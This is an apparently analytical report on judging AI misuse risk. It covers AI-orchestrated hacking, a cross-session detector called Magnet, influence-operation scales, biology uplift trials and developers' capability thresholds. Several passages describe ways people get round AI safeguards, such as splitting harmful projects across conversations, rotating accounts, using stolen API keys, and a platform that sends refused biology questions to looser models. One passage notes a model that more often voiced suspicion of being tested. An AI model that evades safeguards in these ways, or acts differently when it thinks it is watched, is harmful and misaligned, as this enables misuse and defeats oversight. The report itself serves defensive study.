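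Guru and colleagues attribute the attack's danger to orchestration. The attackers connected Claude to a set of hacking tools and let it carry out one stage of the attack after another. Claude searched for weaknesses, decided what to examine next and adapted to systems nobody had told it to expect. People set the goals and directed the final removal of data. ATT&CK has no entries for this orchestration. It catalogues what an attacker does, so an attack looks much the same in it whether a person or an AI agent chose each step.

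One extreme case cannot show how much orchestration adds to harm. GTG-1002 scored 100, which requires full marks on every part, so it also had top marks for intent, skill and impact. Researchers would need to rate the other accounts for orchestration and check whether it was still associated with harm among users of similar skill and intent.

Later cases do suggest that orchestration increases what a few people can do. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who used AI agents against 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. A separate group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. It ran several lines of work in parallel, and some continued while its members were away.

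But orchestration may become a less useful indicator over time. Freely available software now provides much of the same set-up, and Anthropic found orchestration among every class of attacker it investigated. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate dimensions, and assessors should too. An agent can attack more targets in a night, but the harm still depends on which targets it attacks and what the attacker does with the access.

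### More dangerous attackers or better detection?

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%, and this rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two halves of the study, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points.

Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what users wanted. Activity aimed at discovering accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This pattern could appear if attackers were moving from preparation to live operations, or if Anthropic's detection had improved most for activity inside networks. Fuller summaries in the second half could also have raised the scores, but the median number of techniques stayed at 16, which is some evidence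 against that explanation.

The cut-off may exaggerate the change. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a general rise of six points would move the share above the cut-off from 33% to 56%. Anthropic could test the rival explanations by rescoring the whole year with one version of its classifiers, and by comparing only accounts that came to its attention in the same way. For now, the rise is good evidence that Anthropic's investigators are handling more serious cases, but much weaker evidence about attackers in general.

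### Capability gathered across sessions

ARiES combines what a user seems to want with what the model can provide. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue for tracking the two separately because users can easily disguise their intent, for example by claiming to be students. What the model produced is harder to disguise, so they propose keeping a record of it across all of a user's conversations.

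The record matters because a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and request each in a new conversation, where the model can't see the others. Isak and Dressman tested this on nine models with two projects, a phishing attack and an improvised incendiary weapon. They counted a run as successful if the results met at least half the items on a scoring list. The success rate was 18.7% when the whole project was in one message, 26% when it was spread over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when it was split across separate conversations. Splitting the work made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

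Magnet, their detector, relies on experts to list the components that each type of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only what the assistant produced and marks every component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the sessions with a logical OR, which means that a component stays on the user's record once it has appeared. For an attack with five components, the record might develop like this:

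| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User's record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This user has three of the five components, and Magnet raises a flag if that share reaches a threshold the company has chosen. The second appearance of component A does not change the share, and neither would a hundred conversations about cooking. A reviewer can see which components led to the flag.

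Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One detector judged each session separately, and the other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of attacks caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
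| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% (implied by the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

If half the scenarios were attacks, the detectors caught about 75, 121 and 126 of them respectively. Looking across sessions clearly helps, but a lead of five attacks is too small to show that Magnet is better than the other method that does this. The researchers also flooded a user's history with copies of one session to crowd out the rest. At 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Results with fewer copies were erratic, and at 15 copies the 20-message detector led Magnet by 71% to 62%.

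If we again assume an even split, Magnet wrongly flagged about 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. If one user in 10,000 is dangerous, a company using it would flag about 476 harmless users for every dangerous one. The real figure could be worse, because the harmless scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, whereas a security trainer who builds phishing exercises would collect many more of the listed components than most people do. A record that keeps every entry will also fill up over years of innocent use, so a working system would probably have to let old entries expire.

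Attackers can also avoid building up a record in one place. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker stays on a single account, but Anthropic found one propagandist in Bangladesh rotating through 29. Magnet would have split that person's record into 29 pieces. Anthropic also found criminals using stolen API keys to run attacks, which made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners, so Magnet might have flagged the victims of the theft. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. If different companies run those models, no single company has the full record.

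### What the model can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack through a long sequence of steps. This is closer to how GTG-1002 worked than separate puzzles are, because the model has to keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes. The result depends heavily on the set-up, and getting through an undefended network doesn't show that a model could do the same while a security team was trying to stop it.

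Developers use tests like these to assign capability levels. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity.

A more capable model will not necessarily appear in more misuse cases. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and the attackers it caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic says safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Those safeguards may explain the finding, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers who used them.

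### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public debate or political decisions at least partly by covert means. Its success is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know what the operators wanted and can't easily tell whether anyone changed their mind. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes measuring how far the content spreads instead. Investigators identify where the operators planted it, then look for breakouts, the moments when it reaches a new audience.

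| Category | What has happened | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | A pro-Chinese spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
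| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | A *Los Angeles Times* article that included tweets from fake Russian accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | An actor sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, which led to senior resignations |

The category describes potential impact at one moment, and an operation can move down as well as up. Category Six differs from the others because an operation can reach it by calling for violence, even if hardly anyone notices. In 2016, Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns to one of them. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the operation in Category Six, because anyone who discovered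 the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent. That is sensible for setting priorities, but it means a higher category does not always indicate a larger audience.

Anthropic applied the scale to influence operations in its September 2026 report. Of nine cases, it put one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. It gave no category for the ninth, a group of users who wrote material for Russian state media, although it says state outlets gave operations their widest genuine reach. The scale suits operators who start with no audience, but a state broadcaster already has one.

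Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with Nimmo's definitions. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which sounds like Category Two. An operation in the Central African Republic was rated Category Four partly because it used a radio station that Russia's Wagner Group had created, while one linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group was rated Category Two even though it used that group's own television and radio outlets. The Central African material also appeared in local news outlets, which may justify the difference. If two people rated the same cases independently, comparing their ratings would show how much the category depends on who assigns it.

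A low category can mean that the operation was poor or that somebody stopped it early. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* supports the first explanation, finding that AI has made influence operations faster and larger while their content remains poor. But Anthropic can sometimes see an operation while the people behind it are still preparing material, and it shut several down before they had built an audience, so the ratings of those operations partly reflect how quickly Anthropic acted.

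Other operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale is inadequate for these cases, and proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations and efforts to become part of a community. In the Iranian opposition case, for example, the operators had an AI agent imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know the account was AI-assisted. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Those people could be in danger if the profiles leaked, whatever the operation's category.

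The Breakout Scale measures what happens after publication, so it is little help to a reviewer deciding whether someone drafting posts is running an influence operation. Anthropic's cases suggest some earlier signs. Users asked Claude to make text sound less automated, to remove the name of a state source, or to present claims as confirmed after Claude had flagged them as unverified. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that wanted help editing internal work reports and writing code to automate logins on several social media platforms.

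Volume is a poor sign by comparison. One operator in Kenya ordered political posts in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template to promote retail brands. Requests to hide who is behind a message are more promising, since covert influence operations conceal their source, but advertising agencies and ghostwriters make some of these requests too. Anthropic chose its nine cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often people in ordinary marketing ask for the same things.

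## Signs of biological and chemical weapons misuse

Work towards a biological weapon might look like ordinary laboratory science for years, whereas hacking leaves victims and propaganda eventually has to be published. There appears to be no public record of anyone making a biological weapon with a frontier model's help. Assessors therefore rely on indirect signs from the user accounts of people doing worrying research and from tests of what models can do.

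### Five worrying research projects

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The company believes no private firm had published such evidence before.

| Case | What raised concern | What stayed unclear | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grant application for altering a virus | The changes would make it more dangerous, and the work would take place at a military institute | Whether the aim was protection or a weapon | Nothing at first, then editing of research papers |
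| 2. Plan to study how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Pandemic potential, a hidden location and signs that the group held real samples | The purpose, and how far the work would go | Mostly clerical help from two weaker models |
| 3. Grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | A state-linked laboratory and access through an anonymous reseller | Whether anyone would use the findings to strengthen a virus | A full draft in about an hour |
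| 4. Catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Some entries suited paralysing agents as well as painkillers | Whether anyone wanted the harmful compounds | Help with both, largely unblocked |
| 5. Redesign of several toxins | Instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | The reason for the vagueness | Design work and report writing, largely unblocked |

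The first case began with a single request that Anthropic's biology classifier blocked. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute on making a virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. The research aim or the military setting would have been easier to explain alone, because vaccine developers study how viruses change and armies want to protect soldiers from disease.

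Investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and went through a service that kept no record of what they typed. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the software to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards, and wrote a test to check that questions Claude normally refuses did not reach Claude.

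That is clear evidence of evasion, but mostly by the operator, who wanted to keep customers happy. A virologist using the platform may have known little about how it worked. In the third case, the random email address and anonymous servers likewise belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom wrote the grant application. A reviewer who assumes that one account means one person could blame the scientist for the reseller's evasion, or the other customers for the scientist's project.

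In the second case, the signs of concealment seem to come from the researcher, who used a privacy-focused email provider and servers in the United States while exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The toxin researcher's instruction to keep the reports vague is also a direct sign of concealment. It might mean that the programme had something to hide, but it might also reflect commercial secrecy or a habit common to all state-funded work in that country.

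### Why Anthropic banned the accounts anyway

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. In the two toxin cases, it gives use from an unsupported region as the reason for the bans. A user's location is much easier to establish than what a scientist hopes to do with a discovery, and a ban based on location does not require evidence of intent.

It may be impossible to learn a user's purpose from their account. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so an investigator would have learned very little even from a sincere denial. Anthropic also thinks that people who openly state malicious intent are probably unsophisticated. The absence of stated intent should therefore reassure a reviewer much less about professional biologists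 than about planned violence.

The five bans are therefore not five confirmed attempts at misuse. Counting them that way would make evasion of regional controls appear in every "dangerous" case, partly because Anthropic bans people for it. The company's figures suggest that evasion is a weak sign of misuse. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Those users presumably had to evade the same controls. If so, evasion is common among harmless scientists in those countries and does little to distinguish dangerous projects.

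Anthropic's classifiers kept the second researcher on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considers unable to do expert-level biology. But they let most of the toxin work through, as Anthropic intended, because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could kill on a large scale. They are not designed to block novel toxins that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified.

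Outsiders cannot check these accounts. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, along with the specific agents and techniques, because exposure could harm the working scientists involved. That is a good reason, but it leaves the company as the only public source. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it runs the kind of verified access programme it recommends. It did share its findings on the first case with governments and other AI companies, so some outsiders have seen part of the evidence. Independent biologists could also read the conversations in confidence and publish whether they agree with the company's interpretation. For now, the cases are fairly good evidence that scientists evade access controls to use Claude, but weak evidence about what those scientists wanted.

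### Four ways to test a model

Accounts can show that people are interested in a model's help with dangerous biology, but an assessor also needs to know how useful that help is. Evidence of its usefulness comes from knowledge tests, expert probing, computer-based uplift trials and laboratory trials, listed from furthest from real harm to closest.

Knowledge tests measure how well a model answers questions with no human user involved. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The post, by one of the people who later ran a laboratory trial, explains why such scores have become less useful. While models did worse than experts, companies could cite the tests to help rule out a serious risk. Once models did better, the tests could no longer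 provide that reassurance, but they did not show danger either, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to help someone do the laboratory work.

Newer tests are meant to be closer to what scientists do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. AI agents got only the information the laboratory had at the time and had to propose the next step. Graders compared each answer with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria (95% intervals of roughly 33% to 49%). Each agent attempted each task only once, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one available.

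The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist can supply such a hint but a novice probably can't, so a low score for a model working alone may be more reassuring about novices than about experts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another test, with 100 routine tasks. The tasks use raw experimental data because charts chosen for scientific papers leave out much of the ambiguity that laboratory workers face.

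In expert probing, specialists use the model themselves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the system card for Anthropic's newest models, quotes the results of one such exercise. (A system card is a developer's published account of what a model can do and how it behaved in tests.) Expert teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other believed they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

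Those figures are participants' guesses about what would have happened without the model, and such guesses can be wrong. In the laboratory trial described below, people who had only the internet grew more confident over time that a model would have helped them, while people who had a model grew less confident that it was helping.

A computer-based uplift trial uses a control group to measure, rather than guess, how much AI models help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with several AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions and switched between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience,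 did longer computing tasks and stayed in one condition.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had no AI models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices failed to elicit the models' best answers or overruled correct ones. Safeguards had little effect, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

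Laboratory trials come closest to real harm because participants have to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest one published so far (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026; LLM stands for large language model). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks used harmless materials and stood in for the stages of making a virus. Participants received goals but no methods, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who was in which group.

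The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio was therefore 5.2/6.6, or about 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taken alone, this result is compatible with models cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

Other results favoured the models. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any improvement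 at 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

The other laboratory evidence is weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten staff with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic engineering task, with or without an AI model. The pilot found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With five people in each group, even four successes in one and one in the other would not have been statistically significant.

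No one appears to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models. The published trials described here all concern biology, although developers' thresholds also cover chemical weapons. An assessor should therefore be more cautious about applying the results to chemistry than to biology.

### Why the trials disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
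| Work | Questions and computing tasks | Hands-on laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on one task | Up to 156 hours in all |
| Models | Mostly from the first half of 2025 | Mostly from the first half of 2025, with newer ones added in August |
| Uplift ratio | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 for the core tasks (0.24 to 2.62), 1.42 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, above that of the internet group.

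But a small sample can't account for the whole gap. The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the interval for the computer-based tasks begins at 2.63. If both trials had measured the same effect, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred attempts, so the effects probably differ.

Model date explains very little of the difference in uplift between the two trials. Both used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The laboratory trial found lower uplift even though its participants also received the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end. Safeguards can't explain the difference either, because Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers turned off.

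Users' skill may have played a part. Some of the people in the computer-based trial had experience testing AI models, while those in the laboratory had four hours of training. In the laboratory group, 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work, although several tasks required them to judge something by eye. But heavier users did not clearly do better in the cell-growing task, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have changed the result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

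The biggest difference between the trials is probably the work they required. Participants in the computer-based trial only had to give a correct answer, while those in the laboratory had to recognise that an answer was correct, find the right materials, carry out the work and notice if it went wrong. The internet group's success rate also limited how large the ratio could be on some laboratory tasks. In that group, 55.3% succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded about 1.8 (100/55.3), even if everyone with a model had succeeded.

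*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) went back to participants' conversations and notebooks and found a cause for the laboratory result other than tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Many people had taken the result as evidence that tacit knowledge is important. The paper examined a task in which participants had to choose components on a computer before assembling them at the bench. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 ordered materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed, which made bench skill look like the obstacle.

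Many of the 56 had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. By the reanalysis, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was

12 / 29, or about 41%, instead of 12 / 56, or about 21%.

Of the 48 people who failed after ordering materials, 31 had therefore made a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed. Some of them would presumably have failed at the lab work anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the problem to wrong advice from the models, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. These researchers work at RAND and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Several of the people behind the computer-based trial also work at SecureBio, so the two studies are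 not fully independent.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already warned that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. A single success shows that a barrier is not absolute, but it doesn't show how many people tried and failed. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells difficult because the skills usually pass from teacher to student, yet most of the internet group managed it.

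The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a lot of knowledge, but that it helped them much less in the laboratory than it could have, partly because they could not tell good advice from bad. Newer models give better advice, so a trial today might well find more uplift, though nobody has shown how much more. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never joined the stages into one continuous process. The trial could therefore understate how much current models help and overstate how close a novice would be to a weapon.

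The risk of attack would not rise in proportion to the uplift ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, but it makes sense that the risk would rise less than the uplift, since laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

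### How evidence becomes a threshold

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers can't wait for a trial like this before deciding how to release a model, so they rely on quicker tests to judge whether it has reached their capability thresholds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has reached CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

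Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* associates known weapons (the CB-1 threshold) with individuals or small groups that have limited resources, and new weapons (CB-2) with better-resourced actors, possibly including expert teams, who might cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Trials with novices therefore provide useful evidence about CB-1 but little about CB-2, which calls for tests with experts. That month, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low with substantial uncertainty.

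Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical level if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework uses the same labels for hacking, with different criteria.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use yellow and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, so developers can act while the evidence is still uncertain. A red line marks a risk that they consider intolerable, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment.

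The evidence is usually too weak to show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers also need a rule for doubtful cases. The most common rule is to apply the safeguards unless the developer can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI followed this rule in July 2025 when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a range of models that year, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed its yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

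When a developer classifies models as a precaution like this, a label can describe either a model's ability or the developer's uncertainty about it. An assessor who reads that a model is High would benefit from checking which of the two the developer meant, because a precautionary label does not prove that the model provides uplift.

The rule also requires companies to have safeguards ready before they need them. METR's post separates the date when a company should start building safeguards from the date when they must work reliably, because classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started only after a trial had found high uplift would have to delay its release or release the model without safeguards. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. This approach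 suits a model that stays on the company's own servers, where the company can tighten safeguards later, but not one whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

### Results for and against CB-2

The system card passages in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* contain evidence both for and against Claude Mythos 5.2 having reached CB-2, and Anthropic decided that it had not.

| Result | Direction |
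|---|---|
| Most participants thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | Towards the threshold |
| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Towards the threshold |
| No report from any expert team has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Against |
| The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature of only shallow relevance | Against |

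If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model cut 120 hours of work to 16, a speedup of about 7.5 times. This measures how quickly the teams produced their reports, but the feasibility scores suggest that none of the plans would have worked well. The result therefore does not meet a threshold for developing new weapons, even though the speedup sounds close to replacing an expert.

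The model's poor judgement of novelty is especially relevant because a rare expert is valuable partly for knowing which new ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 notes that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The low feasibility scores are only partly reassuring. The expert teams reported significant practical problems, but these sometimes came from the software around the model, and better tools could remove those without any change to the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) also reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder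 to predict.

The blogger agrees with Anthropic's decision but reasonably asks what result would have changed it. If a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is below the cutoff, readers should be able to find out whether 5 would be above it. Without a stated cutoff score, a company could accept a series of small increases without ever having to act. Comparisons over time are also difficult because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous edition, so Anthropic may not have judged its spring and autumn models by the same standard.

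### The cost of precaution

In February, Anthropic's main measure against new biological and chemical weapons was to keep monitoring what its models could do. By September, it was applying expanded biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5, even though it judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It had made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it evidently wanted the public to be protected even if such a judgement was wrong.

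Biology safeguards often block researchers with harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Under Anthropic's revised standard, about 85% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests got through before or after the changes, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether the loosening was safe.

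When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, so a scientist still gets help, though its quality may be lower. Organisations that need more can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Vetting applicants gives the company information it could not get from the wording of a request, but credentials also have limits. The researcher studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and might have passed a credentials-only check if the institution had been in a supported country.

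## What violence risk assessment has learned

Professional violence risk assessors work mostly with patients and prisoners. Researchers in the field have followed up thousands of assessed people, including many whom the assessors thought harmless, and AI companies have published no comparable follow-up.

### Three ways to reach a conclusion

An unaided judgement is a professional's opinion of the risk, reached without a set procedure. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that clinicians may impose some structure of their own, but that it varies between clinicians and perhaps between patients. The approach is quick and lets clinicians consider whatever seems important about a person, so two clinicians may consider quite different things.

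Statistical scoring, which the field calls actuarial assessment, works like insurance pricing. A tool's developers find characteristics that were associated with violence in past samples and give each a fixed weight. The assessor adds up the points and looks up how often people with that total were violent. Suppose a tool gives three points for an offence before the age of 18 and two for breaking parole. A man who has done both gets five points, and if 30% of people with five points were violent within five years, his estimated risk is 30%. Because the tool doesn't score physical health, the estimate stays at 30% even if he has since had a stroke and can't walk.

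In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates each factor on a fixed list and then judges the risk as low, moderate or high without adding up a score. This lets the assessor take into account circumstances such as a stroke, but it also lets in bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) acknowledges criticism that the method combines information informally.

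Both structured methods have better support than unaided judgement. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgements, that compared tools directly with unaided judgement. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, and the advantage remained after the researchers allowed for risk of bias. The earlier evidence was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none of the earlier systematic reviews had compared tools directly with unaided judgement. Two thirds of the studies underlying those reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinical opinion.

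The 2025 result concerns total scores, though, which assessors using structured professional judgement aren't supposed to calculate. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) is the better source on their final judgements. It collected assessors' low, moderate and high ratings and found no evidence that structured judgement was more or less accurate than statistical scoring.

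The choice between structured judgement and statistical scoring depends mostly on what the assessment is for. Hospitals tend to prefer structured judgement because it helps them plan treatment. According to *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, researchers on violent radicalisation have largely overlooked or discarded statistical scoring. One likely reason is that there are too few attackers to calculate reliable weights. AI companies looking for planned attacks also have too few cases.

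### The HCR-20

The HCR-20 is a structured professional judgement tool for assessing the risk of violence in general. Its 20 factors fall into three groups, historical, clinical and risk management, which give the tool its initials. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* calls it the most commonly used violence risk instrument in the world, though some of the tool's developers work at the university. The current version dates from 2013, and *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) sets it out on one page.

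| Group | Period | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The person's past | Violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, violent attitudes, response to treatment or supervision |
| Clinical | A recent period that the assessor specifies | Insight, violent ideation or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, response to treatment or supervision |
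| Risk management | A future period that the assessor specifies | Professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, stress or coping |

Response to treatment or supervision appears in all three groups. Someone who ignored doctors for ten years may have cooperated since March but be about to move to a town with no clinic. A single rating would hide these changes.

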